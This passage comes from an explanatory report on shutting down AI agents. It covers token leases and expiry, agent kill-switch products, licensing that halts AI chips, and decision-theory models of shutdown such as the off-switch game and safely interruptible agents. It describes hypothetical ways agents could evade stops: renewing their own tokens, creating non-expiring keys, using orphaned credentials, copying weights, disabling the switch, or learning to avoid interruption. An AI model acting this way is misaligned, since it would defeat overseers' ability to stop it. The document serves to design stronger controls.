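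Their solution was the *lease*, a right that ends at a set time unless its holder renews it. A workstation might get a ten-second lease on a file. During those ten seconds, it can read its copy without checking with the server, and the server needs the workstation's approval to change the original. If the workstation has crashed or the network is down, the server waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change. The lease can expire without any message getting through because its end time was set in advance.

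Compared with asking before every read, the messages needed to renew leases fall to a fraction

1 ÷ (1 + R × t),

where R is the number of reads per second and t the length of the lease in seconds. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads per second on their own system, so a ten-second lease cuts these messages to about 10 percent. A 60-second lease would cut them to 2 percent, but by then the saving hardly matters. With ten-second leases the server's total load was already within 5 percent of what it would be if leases never ended. A much longer lease would save little work and leave the server waiting longer after each crash.

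In a variation for standard files that every workstation used, Gray and Cheriton proposed that the server broadcast lease renewals to all the workstations at once. To change one of these files, the server would leave it out of the next broadcast and wait for the old leases to expire. Similarly, an overseer could stop a whole group of agents by leaving the group out of the next renewal, without having to locate each agent.

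A workstation can renew its lease on a file early, before it needs the file again. This makes reading faster, but an idle workstation will keep renewing leases on files that nobody is using. A background program that refreshes an agent's tokens can likewise extend the agent's access for weeks after the job is finished.

### One hour or five minutes

If an overseer blocks an agent's next token renewal at a random moment, the agent keeps its access for half the token's lifetime on average and for the full lifetime at most.

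| | 1-hour token | 5-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Further calls, on average | 18,000 | 1,500 |
| Further calls, at most | 36,000 | 3,000 |
| Renewals per agent per day | 24 | 288 |

These averages apply if the agent renews at the last moment. Most systems renew earlier, to leave time to retry if a renewal fails, which lengthens the exposure. If the agent renews halfway through, its newest token always has between half and all of its life left, so the average rises to three quarters of L. The agent can then make an average of 27,000 further calls with the one-hour token and 2,250 with the five-minute one.

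In return, the agents can keep working through a short failure of the server that issues the tokens. With one-hour tokens renewed at the halfway point, the server can be down for just under 30 minutes before any agent loses access. With five-minute tokens, a ten-minute failure stops every agent. A company that wants five-minute tokens therefore needs a very dependable token server, or work that can wait.

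Many services cannot tell when a token has been revoked, so revocation is not a reliable substitute for short token lifetimes. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares two designs. In one, the service checks the current state of each session with a central server, where an administrator can end the session. In the other, the token carries a digital signature and all the information the service needs, so the service decides without contacting another system. The second design handles heavy traffic better and works between organisations, but has what the draft calls "limited revocability".

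For tokens of the second kind, AARC's *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes*, guidance for research services, suggests a default of one hour and advises against going below 15 minutes. An agent making 10 calls a second could make 9,000 in 15 minutes. The reason given for the default is that an hour is typically long enough for someone to log in and use a service. That reason is weaker for agents, which can fetch new tokens without interrupting anyone.

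Revocation is still worth trying first. The engineer in the earlier database example gets an alert after 60 seconds and needs five minutes to decide. If revocation works within a minute of that decision, the agent will have made at most 4,200 calls. If it fails but the engineer has also blocked renewals, a five-minute token expires at most 11 minutes after the fault began, by which time the agent could have made 6,600 calls. A one-hour token could last 66 minutes, long enough for 39,600 calls.

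### Wrong clocks and late writes

A lease works only if the clocks are roughly right. Gray and Cheriton calculated the time a holder could safely use as

usable time = lease term − message delay − allowance for clock error.

A lease with a very short term may expire before it reaches the holder. If the holder's clock runs slow, the holder may keep using a lease after it has expired by the server's clock. A fast clock only causes unnecessary renewals.

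In the 1989 design, the workstation checks the time and stops itself. Gray and Cheriton assumed that machines might crash or lose messages but would otherwise follow the rules. An overseer can't assume that a faulty agent will follow the rules, so the service that receives the agent's requests should check the expiry against its own clock, which the agent should not be able to change.

A program can act on an expired lease even if it wasn't designed to evade the limit. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that obtains a lease on a file, then freezes while its computer frees unused memory. The lease expires during the freeze. The program then resumes and writes to the file, even though another program may now hold the lease. Checking the time just before writing doesn't fully solve this, because the freeze can come between the check and the write.

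The remedy is a *fencing token*, a number that goes up with each new lease. The program sends its number with every write, and the storage system rejects any write whose number is lower than the highest it has received. In an example from Hazelcast, which makes software for coordinating groups of computers, the first program gets number 1 and freezes. The second gets number 2 and writes with it. When the first resumes and tries to write with number 1, the storage system rejects the write.

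If no other agent takes over from one that an overseer has cut off, the storage never receives a higher number and accepts the cut-off agent's late write. The overseer can prevent this by taking the next number itself and sending it to the storage as part of the stop.

Fencing does not stop work that a service has already accepted. An agent with a five-minute token could schedule a deletion for midnight, queue 500 emails or start a rented server that runs for a week. All of these would continue after the token expires if the service checks the token only when it receives the request. For delayed work, the service should check that the agent still has permission just before acting. A rented server could have its own lease and shut down unless someone renews it.

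### Who can renew

Expiry does not stop an agent that can renew its own credentials. In many systems, a program receives a short-lived *access token*, which it uses for its work, and a *refresh token*, which it exchanges for new access tokens. If the agent holds both, the short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen access token, but the agent can continue for as long as the refresh token works.

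The agent's gateway is a better place for the refresh token than the agent itself. The gateway can attach the access token to each request after the request leaves the agent, so the agent never has either token. A separate program can then renew access only if the job is still open, the agent has stayed within its caps and the person responsible has confirmed the work within the last half hour.

An agent that can create credentials is harder to contain. Many services let a user with sufficient permissions create an *API key*, a password for programs, that never expires. If an agent's token keeps running out before a long job is done, the agent might create such a key to finish the job. It would then keep its access even if the original token were not renewed. To prevent this, the service can refuse to let the agent create credentials, or give every credential it creates the same end date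 as the original and no wider permissions. Revoking the original should then also cancel the others.

Agents can also find credentials that someone else left behind, as the coding agent at PocketOS did. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post by two of the agency's security specialists, warns that an agent may find such "orphaned credentials" even if its own permissions are narrow. According to the post, people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. An expired key in an old log is harmless, so short lifetimes limit this risk too, but only if the company applies them to all its credentials, not just the agent's.

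The post also recommends tokens that work only for their rightful holder, because anyone who obtains an ordinary token can use it. With *Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession*, the sender must also sign each request with a private key, so a token copied from a log is useless by itself. This protects against token theft, but a faulty agent that has both the token and the key can still use them.

### How agents get identities in 2026

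The NIST post describes a common shortcut in which people give an agent their own username and password. Nobody can then tell from the logs whether the person or the agent acted. Stopping the agent is also awkward, because cancelling the password locks out the person too. NIST wants each agent to have its own identity and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it.

Much of the technology already exists. *OAuth* is a standard that lets a program obtain limited access to an account without the owner's password. *SPIFFE* issues cryptographic identities to running programs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how companies could apply these and other standards to agents. It asked the public how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and how to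 limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk in November. NIST has published a summary of the comments but is still collecting feedback, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page from the NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".) The planned result is a practical guide for companies that run their own agents. Its initial scope excludes agents that arrive from untrusted outside sources, such as strangers' agents placing orders with a shop.

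The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on the same problem. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by employees of OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division, Okta and other companies, proposes applying existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. An early version called for short-lived credentials with an explicit expiry time. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, which is not yet a finished standard.

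### Products that cut agents off

Software companies already sell kill switches for agents. TechTarget, a technology publisher, recommends that the switch work in fractions of a second and block or restrict the agent if the controlling software loses its connection. Two current products, however, take effect only after a person acts.

Okta, whose software manages logins for companies, says that its kill switch for agents is manual and that automatic triggers are planned. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that issues its tokens. The agent then cannot get new tokens, but unless the administrator also revokes the ones it already has, they remain valid until they expire, so only a short token lifetime would end its access quickly.

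MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, takes a different approach with its Agent Kill Switch, described in *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*. One program watches an agent's traffic for warning signs, such as leaked personal data, and flags them for review. If a person then quarantines the agent, the kill switch blocks it at the *model proxy*, the gateway between the agent and its AI model. MuleSoft says that the block takes effect instantly and that staff can reverse a mistaken quarantine in seconds.

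"Instantly" applies only after a person has decided. If the review takes five minutes, an agent making 10 calls a second will make 3,000 more calls in that time. The default settings also suppress further alerts of the same kind about the same agent for an hour, so a reviewer who misses the first may not get another until that hour is over.

The block also covers only model proxies on which the company has installed the kill switch, and MuleSoft's instructions do not mention revoking the agent's other credentials. An agent cannot plan new steps without its model, but a script it has already started, such as one that deletes files, could keep running with whatever database token it has. The company would have to cancel those tokens separately or let them expire.

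The monitor and the kill switch in MuleSoft's system must identify agents in the same way, or the switch may not block the agent that the monitor flagged. A mismatch can stay hidden until an emergency. A company could find it by quarantining a harmless test agent and checking that its next request to the model fails. It should also check whether the agent's database token still works.

People are more willing to revoke credentials when doing so disrupts less work. Until August 2026, the emergency controls on GitHub, where many companies store their code, cancelled all of a user's credentials at once. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) describes how administrators can now cancel a single type, such as personal access tokens, and leave the rest working. An administrator who is unsure about an alert can then block one route into the code without stopping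 the user's other work.

### Damage before the token runs out

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a five-minute token would have been valid throughout. Expiry limits how long an agent has access but not how much it can do in that time.

A shorter token lifetime does not necessarily help. In the database example, the hazard time is 50 seconds and the alert comes after 60. Even with one-second tokens, a program would keep renewing them until the alert, by which time the agent would have overwritten 600 records. A non-renewable 30-second token would stop the agent after 300 records, whether or not anyone had noticed the fault, but it would also interrupt every legitimate job that takes longer than 30 seconds.

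A token can also include the 200-write cap, so that it expires after five minutes or 200 writes, whichever comes first. When a person approves the deletion of a storage volume, the agent could receive a token that works once, for that volume only, and expires after two minutes if unused.

Some harm also outlasts the token. If an agent downloads a customer list in the first minute and sends it to an outsider, the outsider still has the list after the token expires. A company can reduce this risk by giving the agent only the customer records its current task requires.

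## AI chips that stop without a renewed licence

An agent that has lost its tokens can no longer use a database, but the AI model behind it may still be running. *Offline licensing* would make the chips that run the model stop unless their owner renewed a signed licence. The licence would work like a lease, but it would expire after a set amount of computing instead of a set time. The chip would check the licence itself, so it would need no internet connection.

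### How a licence runs out

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips by updating their *firmware*, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. The licence is a small file containing a chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance. A regulator signs it with a secret key, and the chip holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them.

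1. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence that carries its own ID and a genuine signature.
2. It rejects any licence whose number is not higher than the last one it used. Otherwise an owner could use the same licence forever.
3. It records the new number in protected memory and adds the allowance to a counter.
4. The counter runs down as the chip works. At zero the chip stops and looks for another licence, and without one it refuses to compute.

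*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for a chip that runs at reduced capacity, instead of stopping, once it has used up its licence.

Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and the regulator wants to allow 30 days at full speed. The licence should then be for

10^15 × 86,400 × 30 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 operations.

A chip that is busy half the time would take 60 days to use this up. Petrie prefers to count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits, because they more closely track how long a chip is in use. His sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles a second.

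The protected memory limits how short a licence can be. Petrie thinks existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits that can be set once and never cleared. If each licence used up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits would need licences of about 18 days to last five years. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a random number and wait for a signed reply, much like the heartbeat that answers a gateway's challenge.

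### From one counter to ten thousand

Petrie credits the idea to two earlier reports. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, was published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In the other, Kulp and colleagues at RAND looked for technical features that might let the US government exempt some chips from its export controls. Both reports were broad surveys of ways to govern chips through hardware. Petrie worked out one mechanism in detail and chose its simplest form, which he thought could be added within a year to chips already in use. This version has a single counter, so someone with the right equipment might defeat it by altering one part of the chip.

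*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across each new chip. Each block is a dead-man switch with its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The block also does a small job the chip cannot work without, such as directing data left or right, and stops when its allowance runs out. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5 percent of a chip with 80 billion transistors.

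Petrie chose a design in which chips need permission to keep running because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet.

The most ambitious proposal would let a chip enforce rules about what it computes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. This "guarantee processor" might require a licence only for very large training runs, or stop the training of a model that scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. It could also block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update regularly, for example every three months. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states might have the power to set the rules.

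Mark Nitzberg's suggestion, a message that must reach every data-centre chip each minute, is much simpler and faster but would be far more fragile. A two-minute network fault would stop every chip it cut off. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection or, at worst, carry the new licences to the site on a storage device.

The number of messages would also grow. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips, a thousand blocks on each, and two licences per block per day, which would require about 23,000 signatures a second. Issuing one licence per block per minute would require nearly 17 million a second, all made with keys that should be heavily guarded. Sending a single message to each chip instead would reduce this to about 17,000 a second, but would bring back the single point of attack.

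### Switches that data centres already have

An overseer who controls the building has easier ways to stop a model. "You literally unplug a cable," Vermeer, a co-author of the RAND report, told Hall. But data centres have batteries and generators to keep servers running when the mains fails, so a power cut-off must sit between the backup supply and the servers. Cutting the power also stops every other customer's work on the same circuit. Cutting the network is gentler, since the model keeps computing but can no longer reach anything outside.

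Most large data centres also have a *scheduler*, a program that assigns jobs to machines. It can end a job after a set time, even if nobody has noticed a fault. A quota limits the total computing a team may use, usually measured in chip-hours. A quota of 1,000 chip-hours lasts 125 hours on eight chips but only one hour on a thousand, so the scheduler should also limit how many chips a job can use at once.

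| Limit | What it stops | Longest wait after a decision to stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | One job | Seconds if staff cancel it, otherwise its time limit | Data-centre operator |
| Quota | A team's jobs | Until the team has used its allowance | Data-centre operator or employer |
| Network cut-off | Actions outside the building | Seconds | Data-centre operator |
| Power cut-off | Everything on the circuit | Seconds | Data-centre operator |
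| Nitzberg's keep-alive message | Every chip that stops receiving it | One minute | "The authorities" |
| Embedded blocks with half-day licences | Every chip refused a licence | 12 hours of use | Regulator or group of countries |
| 30-day offline licence | Every chip refused a licence | 30 days at full speed | One or more regulators |
| Guarantee processor with quarterly updates | Every chip refused an update | Three months | Anyone from the owner to a group of states |

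Local switches are faster than licensing and need no new hardware. Licensing is useful when the overseer does not control the building where the chips are running, because a thief has moved them, a buyer has smuggled them abroad, or the operator refuses to act. A regulator on another continent can still stop the chips by declining to sign the next licence.

Petrie argues that chip makers should not decide whether to approve licences, since they might approve them to avoid bad publicity. They could still deliver the licences that a regulator had approved.

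### Tampering and stolen keys

Licensing built into firmware depends on the chip refusing altered software. Many chips will start only with firmware that their manufacturer has signed, and some also reject older versions. Nvidia's documentation for its H100 chip describes both features. But if the manufacturer signs a version with a flaw in the licensing, an owner can stay on that version and exploit the flaw indefinitely. Petrie proposes testing each release thoroughly and pressing owners to install the corrected version, which would then block a return to the flawed one.

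Physical attacks are harder to rule out. An attacker might interfere with the wires that feed the counter, or fire a laser at the chip as it checks a signature. Petrie concedes that his firmware design is open to such attacks but doubts that anyone could repeat them reliably on thousands of chips. The embedded blocks should make this harder still. But their stated purpose is to stop an opponent with perhaps a billion dollars from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation. A laboratory that unlocked eight chips would not defeat that purpose, though eight may be enough to run a model.

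A stolen signing key would be worse, because the thief could write valid licences for any number of chips. Regulators can split the power to sign. If three of them hold one key each and any two can issue a licence together, a thief needs two keys, and licences can still be issued if one key is lost. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. This matters more for the embedded blocks, which have the public key wired into their circuits. Neither an attacker nor the manufacturer can replace the public key, so a stolen signing key would work on that batch for as long as the chips last.

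Someone could also destroy the keys, and the chips would then run out of licences and never start again. Keeping backups in several places protects against this, but it also gives thieves more places to steal the keys from.

### Hospitals, banks and Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, published its case against such controls in August 2025. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls a built-in kill switch "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia's chips are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars as well as data centres. The company cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws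 in it, and the built-in access undermined users' trust.

Part of this argument is about secrecy. Nvidia objects to controls that can disable a chip without the user's "knowledge and consent", but a licence written into the sales contract would not be secret. The designers of the guarantee processor want its plans and code to be public. They would also isolate the mechanism that destroys a chip after tampering, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

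The point about a single failure is stronger. If the licensing service broke down, or a faulty update made chips reject good licences, a bank's fraud checks and a hospital's scan analysis could stop together without an attack. Exempting the chips inside scanners would help little, because a hospital may run its software on rented chips in a shared data centre.

If owners renewed 30-day licences at the halfway point, the licensing service could be down for 15 days before any chip stopped. Chips that slowed down instead of stopping when their licences ran out would leave a hospital with some capacity. The FlexHEG paper (the short name for the guarantee-processor proposal) also lists "irrevocably allowed workloads" among its possible ground rules, meaning computations that no later rule could forbid.

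All these protections also help an owner whom the regulator wants to stop. Petrie would like chips to store several licences to avoid interruptions, but a chip with a full 30-day licence and one spare can run for 60 days after the regulator refuses to issue more. An owner who expected a refusal would have good reason to collect spares like those that traders in China sold before the halt. Regulators could demand proof that a chip had used its old licences before issuing more, which would limit the stockpile but also the hospital's reserve.

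### Who might misuse the switch

A government that controls licences could use them against a rival country, a critical newspaper or a company that refused a demand. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule. They add that guarantee processors could be set up to verify what chips had done without being able to stop them.

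Requiring more signatures to renew a chip's licence makes it harder for governments to license chips without the others' agreement, but easier for them to shut chips down. If five governments must all sign each renewal, none can secretly license its own chips, but any one of them can shut down everybody's by refusing to sign. If any three signatures are enough, it takes three refusals to stop the chips, but three governments can license chips over the objections of the other two.

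Foreign buyers already worry about this. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a backdoor, as PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports. Nvidia denied that they did. A country that feared losing its licences might buy other chips or make its own, which would put more computing outside the scheme. But Petrie thinks licensing could increase exports, because a government might allow sales to customers it didn't fully trust if it could later refuse to renew their licences.

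### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring exported AI chips to have security features meant to locate them, but not to shut them down. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip.

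The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists the options, including inspections, certificates from American companies that operate the chips, and "ping-based" checks. In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 150 km away. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill provides only for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knew the date could move the evidence beforehand.

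On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law, but the leaders had not yet released the final text. The AI Kill Switch Act, which does concern shutdown, is a separate bill.

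In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

On 30 November Nvidia announced that non-US cloud companies that rent out its chips would have to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) notes that the company gave no start date, and cites an estimate that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That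 is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in but not the building.

A regulator could combine tracking with licensing by refusing to renew the licence of any chip found in the wrong place. Licensing is much less advanced than tracking. In 2024 Petrie guessed that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version would take six. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) still described FlexHEGs as "conceptual" and recommended pursuing offline licensing in parallel to reduce risk sooner. The embedded blocks would take longest, since a new chip takes years to design and manufacture.

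### A bad hour on a valid licence

A licence that lasts for weeks suits a danger that takes months to develop. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations on 10,000 chips. Each chip must do 10^22 operations, nearly four times what a 30-day licence in the earlier example allows. The run would take about 116 days at full speed, and the regulator would have three chances to refuse a renewal before it finished.

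Fast agents are a different problem because a monthly licence is unlikely to run out before they do damage. The faulty database agent would overwrite 36,000 records in an hour at ten writes a second, while the chip running it would use at most 1/720 of its monthly licence. PocketOS lost its data in nine seconds, or about 1/288,000 of a monthly licence.

Making the licence smaller does not solve this, because the amount of computing is a poor measure of harm. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, needs roughly two operations per parameter to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. If an agent running on this model writes 1,000 tokens for each action, a 30-day licence for one chip covers about 13 million actions. Any one of them could be a request to delete a storage volume, which needs no more computing than a harmless request.

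Even a guarantee processor that reads everything may not detect a harmful request. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching a computer system for weaknesses. The computation may be the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

Stopping chips is also an imprecise way to stop an agent. A data-centre chip often handles requests from many users at once, and an agent's next request may go to a different chip, so an overseer who let the licences lapse would also stop hundreds of agents belonging to other people. A gateway can instead block one agent by name within seconds.

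### Stolen chips and copied models

Licensing works best against chip theft. In both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off, so a thief who unplugs it cannot use what was left. With the firmware version, the thief might still find spare licences stored on the chip. Spare licences don't work with the embedded blocks, because each licence must match a random number that the block has just generated.

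Copying a model is easier than stealing the chips, since its parameters, or *weights*, are just a large file. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection of ten gigabits a second. If an agent or an intruder sent the weights to a computer whose chips don't need a licence, the copy could keep running after the original stopped.

Chips without an off-switch would be plentiful for years. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. Suppose that growth continued, every new chip had an off-switch from now on, and nobody retired the old chips. After 30 months, the old chips would still provide an eighth of the total computing power. Their share would keep shrinking, but their computing power would stay the same, and running one copy of a model takes only a tiny part of it.

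Vermeer told Hall that defenders could isolate a runaway system with existing security tools if they knew where it was running, but that doing so worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do". He has also explored a speculative alternative, using AI agents to find and disrupt the runaway system.

It would be better to make the copied file useless. The guarantee processor could encrypt the weights before they left the chip, so that only approved chips could decrypt them. An agent could still send the file anywhere, but a computer without an approved chip could not run it. This protection has to be in place before any unencrypted copy gets out, so it cannot help with models whose developers have already published the weights.

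## Decision theory of agents that expect to be switched off

Most of the measures so far make a stop harder to evade. Decision theorists have studied when an agent would gain by evading one. In their models, an agent ranks the possible outcomes and takes the action with the best expected result. "Prefers" refers only to this ranking, not to feelings. Real AI systems fit these models imperfectly, but the models help to identify which designs give an agent a reason to interfere with a stop. Perez credits engineers with real progress on resistance to stopping, but not with a robust solution.

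### Fetching the coffee

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that staying in operation is a useful step towards most goals, so a capable agent might protect itself even if nobody had given it a survival instinct. Stuart Russell of Berkeley put it this way: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable the switch. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes Russell's claim that this holds for "more or less any definite objective".

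The argument assumes that the robot knows about the switch, can do something about it, and would lose more by being off than by resisting. If a second robot would finish the errand, the first loses little by being switched off. The robot may also have other goals. Suppose it gains 10 from getting the coffee and loses 15 by disobeying its owner. Staying on against its owner's orders would help it get the coffee but leave it worse off overall.

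Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a general version of this objection. Self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them overall, so whether the agent would resist shutdown depends on what its goals are and how it weighs them. Predicting resistance even when continued operation would lead to a global catastrophe requires further assumptions, because a catastrophe would wreck many of the goals an agent might have.

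### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot would leave its switch alone. Russell was one of the authors. Their robot is considering an action that has value *u* to a person. It aims to do what is best for that person but does not know *u*. It has three options:

- It can bypass the person and act, which is worth E[*u*], the average of *u* over everything the robot thinks possible.
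- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. A rational person allows the action if *u* is positive and switches the robot off if *u* is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(*u*, 0)].

Suppose *u* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Then

acting = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2,

switching off = 0,

deferring = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring does better by 4 because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. If the person is rational and waiting doesn't reduce the payoff, deferring is never worse than the other two options, since max(*u*, 0) is never less than *u* or 0. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *u* could be positive or negative.

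A robot that is certain *u* is +10 gets 10 whether it acts or defers, so even a small chance that the person will press the switch by mistake gives it a reason to disable the switch. Disabling the switch is sometimes the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

In their paper, the person makes more mistakes when little is at stake. A simpler version, which is only an illustration and does not come from the paper, gives the person a fixed probability *e* of making the wrong choice and adds a cost *c* for waiting. A good action now goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

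0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* − *c* = 6 − 10*e* − *c*.

The robot still gets 2 by acting, so it defers only if 10*e* + *c* is less than 4.

| Overseer | *e* | *c* | Value of deferring | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect and instant | 0 | 0 | 6 | Defer |
| Reliable, takes five minutes | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Defer |
| The same person, with a robot twice as fast | 0.1 | 5 | 0 | Act |
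| Instant but unreliable | 0.45 | 0 | 1.5 | Act |

In the second row, each minute of waiting reduces the robot's payoff by 0.5. A robot that works twice as fast loses twice as much in the same five minutes, which is enough to make it bypass the overseer, even though the overseer is as good at the job as before. Slow oversight therefore lets more harm through and also weakens the agent's reason to accept oversight.

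A more confident robot also has less reason to defer. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.9, acting is worth 8 and deferring 9 − 10*e* − *c*, so it defers only if 10*e* + *c* is less than 1. When waiting is free, the robot in this example defers if it is more likely to be wrong about the action than the person is about the switch. An overconfident robot will therefore defer least, even though it most needs correcting. Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty makes it less useful.

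Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot learned someone's preferences from 30 error-prone comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred to the person, while versions that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. They also proved that if communication carries any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty always avoids supervision, even when the person is perfectly rational.

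The game leaves out other ways for the robot to learn about *u*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that the robot aims to serve the person, which is much of what designers are trying to achieve.

### Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid being shut down without reasoning about it. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and repeats what worked. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work then earns about 0.5 on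 average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody intended to teach it that.

Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. *Q-learning* keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each situation. After every step it moves the estimate towards

reward + γ × (value of the best action in the next situation),

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A similar method, *Sarsa*, uses the value of the action that the program actually takes next. Suppose the robot has just gone outside and someone forces it to stop. Under Q-learning, going outside still gets credit for the box that the robot could have carried. Under Sarsa, it gets only the value of the forced stop, so the robot gradually learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by having it use the action it would have chosen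 without the interruption.

Their proof for Q-learning has conditions. The environment must have a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and rewards must stay within fixed limits. The program must also go on trying every action in every situation. A stop that always worked could prevent that, so the program has to ignore some stops, with the chance of obeying rising towards 1 over time. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets this chance at

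1 − *k* ÷ log *t*

after *t* steps, where *k* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *k* = 1 and natural logarithms, the program would still ignore about 7 percent of stops after a million steps. A smaller *k* makes the stop more dependable but slows the exploration. For an emergency stop this is an awkward price, though it matters less in a simulator, where a missed stop harms nobody.

*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows that deleting interrupted runs from the training data doesn't remove the bias that interruptions introduce. Suppose half the trips along one route hit a jam, and someone always interrupts those trips. Deleting them leaves only successes in the record, so the route looks perfect.

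Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They were unsure whether some algorithms, such as policy search, could be made safe so easily. Policy search methods adjust the agent's behaviour directly, without first estimating the value of each action, and include those commonly used to train language models with reinforcement learning.

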